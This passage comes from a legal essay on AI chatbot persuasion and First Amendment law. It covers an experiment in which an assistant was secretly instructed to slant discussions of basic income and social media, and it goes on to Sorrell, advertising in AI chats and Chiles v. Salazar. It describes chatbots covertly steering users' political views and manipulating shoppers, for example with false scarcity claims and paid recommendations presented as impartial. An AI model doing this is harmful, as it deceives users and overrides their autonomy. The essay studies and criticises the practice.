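A side experiment helps rule out the possibility that the assistant was simply bad at persuading people. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. They secretly instructed it to argue to half of the participants that social media benefits mental health, while the rest got a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes 0.168 standard deviations toward its position, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, the difference was 0.03 and no longer detectable.

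A hidden instruction on this platform could therefore change minds, at least for a few weeks, when people were already talking about the issue. The side experiment does not show that the basic income instruction was as strong as it could have been, because the social media instruction was much more forceful. It told the model not to volunteer any harms, to bring the discussion back to the benefits, and to steer web searches toward favorable research. The researchers also had not preregistered their analysis of the side experiment. But in a separate test, a single conversation about basic income with either of the assistant's two models produced large shifts, of 0.56 standard deviations for DeepSeek and 0.82 for Claude, so both models were able to persuade people on that issue.

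In the side experiment, the conversation was openly about social media, and only the slant was hidden. A chatbot company could similarly slant its answers to anyone who asks about politics, without waiting for a chance to bring the subject up.

### Whether survey experiments overstate the danger

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. Simon (2026) had reached a similar view in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, arguing that persuading people is now the easy part and getting their attention is hard. Generating the text costs almost nothing, but he cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75 once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100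 for traditional campaigning.

Campaigns that used chatbots to text voters in the 2026 midterm elections met the same obstacle. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which only 1.7 percent of the targeted voters responded. A partner in a texting firm put the figure at 5 to 10 percent in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. If 5 percent of voters replied and all of them moved as far as the people in the overt basic income conversation, support among everyone texted would rise by about one percentage point, which happens to match the estimate for eight weeks of covert persuasion. At a response rate of 1.7 percent, the gain would be about a third of a point.

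Two features of the experiment probably inflated the effect. It covered a single issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and the payments produced more conversations, and so more chances to persuade, than ordinary use might. On the other hand, participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more wary. The instruction was deliberately mild, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive or give them biased sources. A company could also slant answers across many political subjects for years, instead of mentioning one policy for eight weeks. The paper is dated November 25, 2026, so other researchers have not had time to repeat the experiment.

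The biggest gap concerns people who ask a chatbot about politics on their own initiative. The researchers consider them rare, citing Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). In one week of September, about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01 percent the user asked whom or what to vote for. But according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), the share about elections or voting passed 5 percent on Election Day, roughly ten times the September figure, so there are more opportunities to persuade people when they are about to vote.

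The researchers also expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be unusually engaged and therefore hard to persuade. This may be true of someone who wants to argue about immigration. It is less convincing for judicial races and ballot measures, where Anthropic found people much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who was torn over the Los Angeles mayoral primary and wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate. Nothing suggests this advice was part of a covert scheme, but a company that wanted to influence such voters would find them willing to listen. For these voters, the effect of 0.168 standard deviations in the side experiment is probably a better guide than 0.034, although no one has tested hidden slant on people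 seeking voting advice.

### What the result means in court

Until now, a state that had to show a court that its chatbot rule addressed a real problem could cite survey experiments that found shifts of ten or twenty points. A company challenging the rule can now reply that those shifts occur only after someone enters a long political conversation, and that in the best field evidence, arguments slipped into other conversations had an effect of about one point. The state could answer that one point is enough to swing a close election, but its own experts could not clearly distinguish that estimate from zero.

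The state has a better argument for a rule against covert persuasion, which does not depend on how many people change their minds. Someone who asks for help with a budget and gets a planted political argument has not agreed to hear it and does not know to discount it. On the autonomy view of free speech, planting the argument wrongs the user even if it doesn't persuade them. Laws against manipulative techniques may still require proof of harm, but a state could also try to treat a covertly persuasive chatbot sold as a neutral assistant as misleadingly advertised.

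The market may also provide some protection, though the evidence is thin. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to find the assistant biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it just as much and did not use it detectably less. Since the researchers were paying them to use it, we can't tell whether they would otherwise have left.

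With overt persuasion, by contrast, the state can easily prove a large effect. But free speech is supposed to allow people to change minds through open argument, and a voter who dislikes a campaign's chatbot can stop replying. To defend a restriction, the state would need to identify another wrong, such as false claims or a hidden sponsor, and show that enough voters have these conversations for it to matter.

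A court may also ask whether a measure milder than a ban would work against covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, since a covert campaign must appear in the chatbot's replies. But an auditor who sent the same questions from new accounts could miss an instruction like the one in their study, which pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions. The audit would need accounts already linked to particular political views, and enough ordinary conversations to catch an argument that appears in about one in thirty.

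## Whether the marketplace-of-ideas argument survives cheap tailored persuasion

Even if a state can prove that open persuasion by chatbots works, it still has to explain why voters should not simply hear the other side and decide. This objection comes from the marketplace-of-ideas argument, which scholars criticized long before people could argue with computers. Some of their criticisms apply equally to newspapers, so those criticisms cannot by themselves justify a special rule for machines.

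### Objections older than chatbots

Coase (1974), an economist, pointed out in *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas* that most people expect officials to be competent and well-meaning when regulating goods, but incompetent and ill-meaning when regulating opinions. He saw no fundamental difference between the two markets. He thought the case for intervention, by the usual economic tests, was stronger for ideas, because people who spread a harmful idea do not bear the harm it causes, and the public is hardly better at judging economic policy than at choosing food. He wanted economists to settle on one estimate of government's abilities and use it for both markets, which might mean regulating goods less. He was not proposing a federal commission to police politicians' speeches.

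In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, Goldman and Cox (1996) examined the claim that people end up with more true beliefs when only market forces regulate speech, and concluded that it rests partly on a confusion about what competitive markets maximize. These markets serve buyers' preferences, and Coase had suspected that the public enjoys the struggle between truth and falsehood more than the truth itself. Buyers also can't inspect information before they receive it, and may be unable to tell whether it is true afterwards. *The Worst Test of Truth* adds that securities regulation and mail fraud law are already based on the assumption that markets are bad at identifying the truth.

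The marketplace-of-ideas argument was weak as an economic argument before chatbots arrived. Its defenders can give up the economics and still rely on the five premises about listeners, truth, replies, volume and officials.

### Listeners who respond to reasons

The experiments lend surprisingly good support to the premise that listeners can weigh arguments, since presenting facts and evidence was the most effective strategy in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. Gullible listeners would presumably respond to flattery at least as well.

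Nobody can check twenty-two factual claims during a nine-minute chat, though people seem able to follow the argument. Even a listener who could check every claim would find no errors if the speaker said only true things and left out other relevant facts.

### Five true arguments

Suppose a listener thinks a ballot measure is as likely to be good as bad, so the odds are 1 to 1. A chatbot gives five true, independent arguments for it, each of which would reasonably multiply the odds by 1.5 if the listener had come across it by chance. Multiplying by 1.5 five times raises the odds to about 7.6 to 1, which is an 88 percent probability that the measure is good. Each equally strong argument against the measure divides the odds by 1.5.

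| What the listener hears | Odds that the measure is good | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Five arguments for | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| Five for, two against | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| Five for, five against | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Twenty for, five against | 438 to 1 | 99.8% |

Real arguments overlap, so the last row overstates their effect. The larger mistake is to treat the arguments as if they had turned up by chance. The chatbot would have looked for five arguments in favor whether the measure was good or bad. If it could have found five equally strong ones in either case, hearing them is no evidence, and a listener who knows this stays at 50 percent. If it can always find five such arguments for a good measure and can find them nine times in ten for a bad one, hearing them raises the odds that the measure is good to 10 to 9, and the listener's belief to 53 percent.

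Language models make this problem worse in one respect. A human advocate who struggles to think of a third argument gives the listener a clue that the case may be weak, but a model that can always produce another plausible argument does not. Economists call the strongest version of this inference from silence "unraveling", where sellers reveal what they know because buyers assume the worst about anything left out. Goldman and Cox note that unraveling works only where buyers can verify what sellers disclose and the law can punish lies.

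The example is discouraging for counterspeech. A reply undoes the effect only if it reaches the same listener and roughly matches the original in strength. If a complete reply reaches half the listeners, average belief is still 69 percent. Even listeners who hear the complete reply only return to 50 percent, where they started. They learn something about the measure only if the better side has more or stronger arguments.

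Disclosing the speaker's aim could help even if no rival replies. The notice must state that aim, as in "This assistant's instructions are to win your vote for the measure," because a reader cannot infer from "Written by AI" that somebody selected the arguments. Real listeners will not adjust as fully as the one in the example. Participants in the candidate experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their views. A notice could also make people discount arguments too much, and a voter who ignores every partisan may never learn why a good measure deserves support.

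Trials deal with this by combining disclosure with reply. Jurors know which side each lawyer represents, and they hear both sides. Goldman and Cox end by comparing the free market in speech with this kind of adversarial system. A voter alone with a campaign's chatbot may know whom it represents, but nobody ensures that the voter also hears the other side.

### Whether truth has an edge

Mill claimed only that people rediscover a true opinion over the ages, which gives little reason to expect the truth to prevail in the week before an election. Schauer, in *Facts and the First Amendment*, thinks it is an embarrassment for the free speech tradition that so many people go on believing falsehoods after hearing the truth.

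Chatbots have provided some of the best evidence on the other side. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth, and the drop lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and found none of them false. A printed correction can't respond to each believer's own evidence, so tailoring may have helped correct false beliefs here.

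Machine persuasion can also promote false beliefs. In 2026, Costello and a larger team reported that GPT-4o could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as well as it could lower it. When they told the model to use only accurate information, it lost much of its power to promote the theories, so truth had an advantage only under that instruction. A campaign has limited reason to adopt such a rule, since the most persuasive methods in Hackenburg's experiments tended to lower accuracy. The rule also wouldn't exclude the five selected arguments, because all of them were true.

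In *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas*, Stucke doubts that more competition between technology companies would help, because companies funded by advertising compete for attention. Stucke cites a study of nearly 126,000 news stories on Twitter, which found that users were 70 percent more likely to retweet false stories than true ones. In an experiment with 742 people, a browser extension that hid toxic posts reduced users' time on Facebook by about 9 percent. A platform that removes such material therefore risks losing business to one that keeps it. Stucke would limit behavioral advertising first and only then use antitrust law to encourage competition.

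This evidence concerns social media feeds and applies imperfectly to chatbots. A company that sells a chatbot as a reliable assistant may lose customers when the chatbot gets things wrong. A company that funds its assistant through advertising faces more of the incentives Stucke describes, and a campaign that runs a chatbot has no customers to lose.

### Conversations that rivals cannot hear

American courts treat counterspeech as a practical alternative to punishment. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water district board, falsely claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor, the country's highest military decoration. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made such lies a crime, but the Supreme Court struck the law down in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, found that the government had not shown why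 counterspeech would not be enough, since people had already ridiculed Alvarez online and in the press. He added that the government could publish a searchable database of medal winners.

Two more justices agreed with the result but not with Kennedy's opinion, so this reasoning had only four votes. The three dissenters, led by Justice Samuel Alito, thought the law put no valuable speech at risk. Even so, the case shows that when a state restricts speech, a court may ask it for evidence that replies would fail.

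A state could produce some evidence that counterspeech fails against chatbots. The defendant in *United States v. Alvarez* lied in front of people who could look up the truth. A campaign's chatbot talks to one voter at a time, and no database exposes a true but lopsided selection of arguments. Bassan, in *Algorithmic Personalization Features and Democratic Values*, makes a similar complaint about social media, where algorithms can send each audience its own message and leave out the people who would object, in effect creating "billions of front page headlines". A campaign could stress lower taxes to one voter and higher spending to the next, and neither would notice the conflict.

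Grosshanten (2026), in *The Marketplace of Ideas at the Anocratic Fork*, separates three easily confused assumptions: that counterspeech is available, that it works, and that everyone can use it equally. Defenders of the marketplace argument have a good answer on equal use where two campaigns compete, because both can rent the same models. A voter can also ask a second chatbot for the opposing case in seconds, which someone reading a leaflet in 1919 could not do. Canvassers have always talked to voters in private, and their opponents answered the general message without hearing every conversation.

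The answer is weaker when the persuader is the company that runs the assistant. A rival can't insert a reply into another company's assistant, and users who don't suspect a slant have no reason to look for opposing views.

Under Alvarez, however, secrecy is first a reason to open conversations to inspection. If rivals cannot answer a chatbot's claims because they cannot see them, a court may ask why the state did not require an archive of the chatbot's instructions and sample replies, much as Kennedy asked about the database. An archive of complete conversations would be harder to defend, since it would expose what voters had said in confidence.

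### Volume without supporters

Wu's *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* argues that American free speech law took shape when speakers were scarce and listeners had time for them. Now attention is scarce, and a government can defeat a critic by drowning out the criticism with other speech. Wu cites research estimating that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, largely to change the subject. In 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, somebody used bots to submit comments under the stolen identities of over 100,000 people.

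Of the five assumptions, the one that volume signals support has held up worst. Officials could once spot an organized letter campaign by its identical wording, but a language model can write every letter differently. The problem has grown since Wu worried about crude bots.

Still, the case for free speech depends less on this assumption than on the others. Money could always buy a large volume of messages, and votes rather than letters decide elections. People who learn that volume means little can ignore it. The lasting harm is to genuine movements, which find it harder to prove their size. An agency that needs to know how many people support a rule can verify identities or commission a poll, and the state can punish impersonation without restricting what anyone argues.

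### Whether officials would judge better

Wu's examples also strengthen the case for distrusting officials, since governments were behind much of the flooding he describes. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, lists recent American reasons for distrust. President Trump returned to office in January 2025 promising to restore free speech. His administration then barred the Associated Press from press events for not adopting the government's preferred place name, and began deportation proceedings against lawful immigrants over what they had said online. An agency with the power to decide which chatbots persuade unfairly could answer to the same people. Kennedy similarly feared in Alvarez that a government allowed to punish lies about medals could go on to punish lies about an "endless list of subjects".

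A reply to Wu, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects that the First Amendment is far from obsolete. On this view, the newer threats stand out only because the Supreme Court has so successfully protected against the older one, government censorship.

Defenders can also point to earlier scares. Bassan recalls the alarm over subliminal advertising, which flashes words or images too briefly for viewers to notice. The Federal Communications Commission condemned the technique as deceptive in 1974. Yet when a Nevada judge considered subliminal messages in a 1989 case, nobody had proved that they could make people act against their will. The tiny effect of covert persuasion in the eight-week experiment should remind legislators of that episode. The comparison fails for open conversations, where large randomized experiments have found clear effects.

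Coase's challenge remains. If officials can police false claims about soap, why not false claims about taxes? The best answer is that officials have a motive to police political claims unfairly, because those claims can threaten their hold on office and soap advertisements rarely do. This is a strong objection to rules that require an official to decide whether a political argument is fair. It is much weaker against a rule that every sender must state its aim, because that rule leaves officials less room to favor their friends.

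### What is left of the case for protection

If truth has an advantage over falsehood only under some conditions, and replies often don't reach the people who heard the original message, the case for free speech has to rest mainly on distrust of the state. That distrust is a reason to oppose rules that let officials choose between arguments, but it allows some rules that bind every sender alike. Someone who trusts open competition to find the truth has reason to oppose almost any interference with it.

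FIRE, an American free speech group, has published another alternative to the marketplace argument, in which free speech is valuable mainly because we cannot understand the world without knowing what people really think. This is a good defense of a leaflet promoting a crank theory, because the leaflet shows what its writer believes. It is a weaker defense of a million machine-written messages, which may reveal only what one sender was willing to pay for.

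The self-government argument supports more regulation. Dawood quotes the Supreme Court's remark in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a "well-functioning sphere of expression" is the whole project of the First Amendment. Dawood would pursue that goal through steps such as disclosure rules and a narrow ban on false election speech, but expects only modest results because current doctrine blocks stronger measures.

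Mei explains that since the 1970s, the Court has shifted from protecting the circulation of information to protecting editorial autonomy, meaning speakers' control over what they say and what others attribute to them. If courts treat a chatbot's output as its company's speech, the company could defend a political slant as editorial judgment, and it would hardly matter whether users end up better informed.

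Listener autonomy can count for or against regulation. Grimmelmann, in *Listeners' Choices*, reads First Amendment cases as consistently honoring listeners' choices, so that willing listeners prevail over unwilling ones. On this principle, a ban on campaign chatbots wrongs a voter who wants to argue with one, even if the chatbot is very persuasive, because the state would be keeping reasons from an adult who asked for them. The same principle supports regulating covert persuasion, because the listeners never chose to hear the argument.

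Francesca Procaccini and Wendy Tam would make this distinction part of constitutional law. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms*, they would have courts uphold a law on algorithmic speech if it served an important interest in health, safety or individual autonomy, did not aim to suppress a viewpoint, and restricted no more than current technology made necessary. They favor rules that give users more control, such as requiring platforms to get users' consent before ranking content by engagement. Courts would have to depart from existing tests to adopt their proposed standard.

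The hardest case is a listener who willingly starts a conversation without knowing that somebody has selected the arguments. Dawood notes that the law can require truthful disclosures in consumer and professional settings when listeners know less than speakers. Extending this to politics would give voters the fact that separates 88 percent from 53 percent in the ballot example and leave the decision to them. The state could also weaken the chatbot by limiting how many arguments it may give, but the state would then be deciding how much a willing voter may hear.

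## Sales pitches tailored with personal data: Sorrell v. IMS Health

In Sorrell v. IMS Health, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law meant to stop drug companies from using personal data to tailor their pitches to doctors. Vermont lost even though American courts protect advertising less than political speech, which should make advertising the easiest kind of tailored persuasion for a state to limit. Anyone defending a rule on selling by chatbot will have to deal with that decision and with the reasons courts protect advertising at all.

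### Protection for the buyer's sake

Until the mid-1970s, the Supreme Court gave advertising no First Amendment protection. It changed course in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), a challenge led by the consumer group Public Citizen, when it struck down a Virginia law against advertising prescription drug prices. As Berman (2015) recounts in *Manipulative Marketing and the First Amendment*, the Court gave three reasons, all of which depend on what an advertisement tells people. First, buyers may care more about prices than about politics, especially poor, sick and elderly patients who can't shop around. Second, informed buyers make the economy more efficient. Third, some advertisements contribute to public debate, such as one that presents artificial fur as an alternative to killing animals. Justice William Rehnquist dissented, objecting that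 choosing a shampoo has little to do with democratic decisions.

Because the protection exists to inform buyers, it does not cover deceptive advertising. Central Hudson made this exclusion the first step of its test and based the doctrine on "the informational function of advertising". Woodcock, in *The Obsolescence of Advertising in the Information Age*, connects the 1976 decision to a broader change in opinion during the 1970s, from the view that advertising manipulates people to the view that it simply tells them about products.

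Personalized selling fits this theory awkwardly. The Virginia ruling was meant to help patients compare prices that anyone could see, and an offer that only one person sees is less useful for comparison. Murgui Orsucci's *Corporations' First Amendment Rights and Algorithmic Cocoons* describes a "commercial marketplace cocoon", in which people see only some of the available products, often on individual terms that they cannot easily compare with anyone else's.

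### What Vermont tried to stop

Drug companies send salespeople, known as detailers, to doctors' offices with samples and medical studies. Pharmacies record who prescribed each drug, and many sold this information to data-mining firms, which compiled reports on individual doctors and leased the reports to drug manufacturers. Detailers used them to work out which doctors might be interested in a drug and how to present it to each one. For instance, a detailer visiting a doctor who favored a competing drug could prepare a comparison.

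In 2007, Vermont passed a law requiring a doctor's consent before pharmacies could sell these records or let them be used for marketing, and before manufacturers could use them to promote drugs. Health researchers, insurers and others could still obtain them. Legislators complained that the "marketplace for ideas on medicine safety and effectiveness" was often one-sided because brand-name companies spent so much on marketing. They also found that the data let detailers tailor their presentations to each doctor's style, preferences and attitudes. Critics of persuasive chatbots now make a similar complaint.

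Data miners and drug manufacturers sued. One federal appeals court had upheld similar laws in Maine and New Hampshire, comparing the records to a commodity such as "beef jerky", but another ruled against Vermont. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc.* (2011), six U.S. Supreme Court justices found Vermont's law unconstitutional.

### Why the law failed

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, objected that the law singled out both a kind of speech, marketing, and a kind of speaker, drug manufacturers. Vermont could give the records to academics who wanted to persuade doctors to prescribe cheaper generic drugs, but detailers could not use the same records to argue back. The Supreme Court compared the law to a ban on trade magazines buying ink. Legislators had also written that marketing goals were "often in conflict with the goals of the state", which persuaded the majority that the law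 targeted a particular viewpoint.

Kennedy saw a strong argument that the records themselves were speech but did not need to decide the point. He also did not have to choose between the commercial speech test and a stricter one, because he thought the law failed either way. He found Vermont's privacy argument weak because pharmacies could share the records with almost anyone for almost any purpose except marketing. He added that doctors who felt harassed could refuse to see detailers.

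Vermont also argued that detailers who used the data undermined the doctor-patient relationship by influencing treatment decisions. Kennedy replied that marketing influences doctors because they find it persuasive, and that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it." He also rejected the argument that less effective marketing would lower costs and improve public health, because a state may not restrict speech for being too persuasive. He wrote that a state cannot ban campaign slogans to reverse a trend in public opinion, or ban truthful advertisements because their jingles are catchy. He added that if Vermont preferred generic drugs, it could argue for them itself.

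Kennedy limited his remark about the fear of persuasion to cases without "circumstances far from those presented here". He did not describe those circumstances, though he cited *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the case about incitement to lawless action. Vermont had never claimed that the detailers' pitches were false or misleading. The ruling therefore gives little protection to a chatbot that lies about a product, but a great deal to one that is honest and persuasive.

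### Breyer's case for the law

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan, thought the majority had mistaken ordinary business regulation for censorship. He argued that Vermont had withheld data that would help companies write better sales messages without stopping anyone from speaking, and that the data existed only because the government regulated prescriptions. Breyer noted that the law can already bar a car dealership from searching for new customers with credit scores it obtained for loan applications.

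Breyer also thought courts should not be suspicious of a commercial rule merely because it singles out a subject or an industry. Electricity regulators, for example, oversee what companies say about electricity, and drug regulators control how companies advertise drugs but not furniture. He warned that if courts examined all such rules closely, they could return to the era of *Lochner v. New York* (1905), when judges struck down economic laws because they disagreed with the policy.

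Breyer would have upheld the law even under Central Hudson. A drug's safety, effectiveness and cost have little to do with what a particular doctor prescribed last year, so he thought a pitch built on that history diverted attention from the facts that mattered. A former detailer quoted in Vermont's legislative record called the data the "greatest tool in planning our approach to manipulating doctors". Kennedy, however, cited Vermont doctors who found tailored visits "very helpful" because the detailers could address their particular practices.

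Both descriptions could be accurate. A shoe seller's chatbot can recommend a better shoe because a customer has flat feet, or a more expensive one because he just got paid, and a ban on using such data would prevent both.

### From a doctor's office to a chatbot

Kennedy called doctors "sophisticated and experienced" consumers, so a state might argue that ordinary chatbot users need more protection. This argument is weaker than it looks because the principle Sorrell applied to doctors came partly from Virginia Pharmacy, where the audience included sick and elderly patients. The argument would be much stronger for a law limited to children.

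A state could also cover every company that uses personal data to sell things, which would avoid Vermont's mistake of singling out one industry. That would remove much of the suspicion that the state was favoring one side of a debate. But the majority treated marketing itself as a type of content, so a ban on using personal data "for advertising" would probably still count as content-based, even if it applied to everyone.

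The difference between a human visit and an automated conversation is more useful to the state. A doctor knows that a detailer works for a drug company and can decline the meeting. Breyer doubted that many doctors would decline, because detailers also bring useful information. People who rely on an AI assistant for their work face a similar choice if they can avoid its sales pitches only by giving it up. The state would have a weaker case if users could turn off personalization or pay for a version without advertisements.

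Detailing was so expensive that companies mostly used it for profitable, patented drugs, which is partly why doctors heard such a one-sided case. If automation makes a conversation cost almost nothing, a maker of generic drugs or a state health department can afford to talk to every doctor too. Kennedy's suggestion that Vermont should answer the marketing with its own speech is more practical now than in 2011.

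The trial court in Sorrell accepted that prescribing data helped detailers sell more new drugs, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, personal information added little to chatbots' persuasive effect. A state could claim a larger effect on shoppers, but under Kennedy's rule, persuasiveness is no reason to restrict speech. If the state instead concedes that the effect is small, it will struggle to show that restricting the data directly advances its interest in protecting shoppers from pressure. It therefore needs a reason for its law that does not depend on how well the pitches work.

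### Whether a general privacy law would survive

Privacy could be that reason. Kennedy wrote that Vermont might have had a stronger position if it had banned the sale and disclosure of prescribing records except in narrow circumstances, citing the federal medical privacy law as a model. Breyer found this puzzling, since a broader law would restrict more information and could hardly be the milder alternative. The majority seems to have cared less about how much information the law withheld than about the state taking sides.

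The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) makes the privacy argument more promising. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to give up control of the app's American operations or face an effective ban. The Court upheld the law without dissent. It assumed the First Amendment applied, but used intermediate scrutiny because it considered the government's aim of keeping the data of 170 million American users from China "decidedly content agnostic". It deferred to Congress's predictions about how China might use the data and did not require the government to use a milder measure, such as disclosure rules or limits on data sharing.

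The government also feared that China could secretly alter what TikTok users saw. The Court did not decide whether this concern could justify the law, because it found that Congress would have passed the law for data protection alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring only in the judgment, was glad that the Court had not endorsed the government's manipulation argument. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote. A state defending limits on personal data therefore has a stronger case if it focuses on data collection rather than manipulation.

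How much safer is uncertain, because the justices stressed that their decision was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate analysis. Espionage by a foreign adversary is also a more serious concern than targeted advertising.

A law would have a good chance of surviving if it let companies use personal data only to provide the service a person asked for, and barred advertising, campaigning and research alike. Each exemption for a favored use would make it look more like Vermont's law. The legislature should also be able to show that it wanted to protect privacy, because the majority in Sorrell used Vermont's own findings against the state.

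Requiring consent would help too, if people had a real choice. Kennedy accepted that letting individuals decide how their information is used can protect a privacy law from challenge, but he called the choice Vermont gave doctors "contrived". They could either agree to unrestricted use of their records or refuse and still have them used by speakers the state preferred.

### Giving the data to rivals

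A government could also require companies to share personal data, rather than restrict it, so that rivals could approach the same customers. New York City tried this in 2021 with a law on food delivery apps. A restaurant could demand the full name, phone number, email address, delivery address and order contents of every customer who had ordered from it through an app. The apps had normally given restaurants only a first name, a last initial and the order. Supporters wanted restaurants to be able to market to their regular customers, whom the apps could already target with advertisements for competitors.

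On August 5, 2026, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the city in *DoorDash, Inc. v. City of New York*. The city no longer disputed that its law regulated speech, and argued for the lenient Zauderer test. The judges refused to apply that test because customers' names and addresses are not facts about the delivery service. Under the Central Hudson test, they assumed that the city's aims were substantial but found that the law fit those aims poorly. The law presumed that customers agreed to share their details unless they opted out, and an opt-out did not carry over to later orders. The city had no evidence that asking customers to opt in, or letting one opt-out cover later orders, would have served restaurants too poorly.

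Judge Michael Park agreed but raised a more basic objection, that helping one industry compete with another is not a substantial interest. A law requiring AI companies to share users' data with rival advertisers would face both objections.

Privacy advocates should be careful about using the Second Circuit's preference for opt-in consent to defend limits on targeted advertising. In New York, an opt-in rule would have reduced the speech that the city compelled. But when a state restricts how companies use data, an opt-in rule restricts more speech than an opt-out rule. The challengers in Sorrell objected to Vermont's law on this ground, because it applied unless a doctor consented. The demand for evidence does carry over, since the city lost under the more permissive test because it could not justify details of the law's design.

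### The case against manipulative marketing

If courts protect advertising because it informs people, perhaps they should give less protection to marketing that works without informing anyone. Berman argues that the Supreme Court has become stricter mainly toward laws that keep truthful information from buyers, and has left room for laws that protect buyers from manipulation. In a 1996 case about liquor prices, for example, several justices wrote that a state may regulate "aggressive" sales practices as well as misleading and deceptive ones. Berman's examples of manipulative marketing include product placement and the color of packaging, which can influence buyers without their noticing. Under this proposal, a state would have to show that the marketing was both manipulative and harmful.

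Ryan Calo, another law professor, has argued that personal data make the problem worse because companies can use them to discover, and even trigger, an individual's weaknesses. A state could add that manipulation does a different kind of harm from threats or lies. If the manipulation is in an app's design, such as a hard-to-find button, the state could also argue that it is regulating conduct, not speech.

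These arguments apply better to hidden persuasion than to an open conversation. The most persuasive chatbots in Hackenburg's study succeeded largely by giving people information, some of it false. Berman's reasoning would protect a chatbot that sells a vacuum cleaner by listing twenty accurate facts about it, no matter how many people it persuaded to buy one.

Courts would also need a workable line between manipulation and persuasion. European consumer law tries to draw one, but Sorrell makes it difficult to do so in the United States. The catchy jingle in Justice Kennedy's opinion conveys almost no information, yet he treated it as protected. Tushnet (2014) observes that information regularly produces emotion, and that courts have been inconsistent about when the law may use emotion. They have approved mandatory abortion disclosures and ultrasound requirements that appeal to feelings. Tushnet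 would ask whether a regulation is discriminatory or factually misleading, rather than whether an emotional appeal is manipulative.

An analysis published by the Cato Institute defends commercial speech from the perspectives of the speaker and the regulator as well as the listener. Under that approach, an advertisement would not lose its protection merely because listeners learned little from it.

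The skeptics are right that a general ban on "manipulative" selling would leave too much to the enforcer's judgment. But a state can often identify more specific practices, such as hiding a chatbot's sponsor or having it tell a customer that two pairs of shoes are left when there are two hundred. A court can check for these much more easily than it can check whether the chatbot took unfair advantage of the customer's insecurity.

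### Advertising inside AI assistants

These distinctions now matter commercially. Kopp (2026) surveyed nine companies in *The Persuasion Pipeline*, a report for the advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy. Seven (Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Snap and xAI) were confirmed or likely to be showing ads in AI chats, using chats to target ads elsewhere, or both. Because the count combines confirmed and likely cases, it is better evidence of the industry's direction than of how common these practices are.

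An assistant has an advantage over earlier advertising systems because users tell it what they want. Someone who asks which mattress is good for a bad back has revealed a health problem and an intention to buy. The system can use that request immediately or combine it with stored information from earlier conversations. Advertisers increasingly set only a goal, such as a sale, for automated systems like Google's Performance Max and Meta's Advantage+. These systems choose who sees which advertisement and in what format, then adjust as people respond. Companies have also built tools for buying within the conversation, including OpenAI's Instant Checkout.

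Kopp adds that conversational systems can personalize the method of persuasion as well as the product, for example by stressing scarcity to one person and popularity to another. The experiments on personal data do not settle how well this works, because none let a chatbot learn from one customer's purchases over months.

A privacy law written for stored records would not cover some of this. As Kopp points out, a system can infer something about a user, act on it and discard it without adding it to a profile. To cover the mattress example, a legislature would have to restrict the use of the conversation itself for advertising, not just the sale or storage of personal data.

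An advertisement's placement also affects how much protection it gets. If a truthful, clearly labeled mattress advertisement appears beside the assistant's answer, the company is in much the same position as the drug manufacturers in Sorrell, and a state would struggle to restrict the advertisement just because it was well targeted. But if a manufacturer has secretly paid for the assistant to recommend its mattress, and the company presents the recommendation as impartial, the state can argue that the advertisement is misleading and fails the first step of Central Hudson. The state would not need to show that personal data made the recommendation more persuasive.

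## One-to-one conversation and machine output as protected speech: Chiles v. Salazar

A chatbot that discusses politics without selling anything falls outside the rules on advertising, so a state that wants to limit it needs another reason for courts to apply a lenient test. The state could argue that a private conversation designed to change someone is a kind of treatment, which it may regulate like any other service. Colorado argued this about counseling and lost eight to one at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). A state could also argue that a machine's words are not speech at all, a question the Court has not yet decided.

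### Why talk therapy counted as speech

Kaley Chiles is a licensed mental health counselor who treats clients only by talking with them. In 2019, Colorado barred licensed counselors from using "any practice or treatment" that attempts to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The law expressly allowed counselors to offer acceptance and support, and to assist someone undergoing gender transition. Violators risked a fine, probation or the loss of their license. Some of Chiles's clients wanted to reduce same-sex attractions or feel more at ease with their bodies, and she wanted to help them. She sued before Colorado took any action against her and challenged the law only as it applied to talk. She accepted that the state could ban physical methods.

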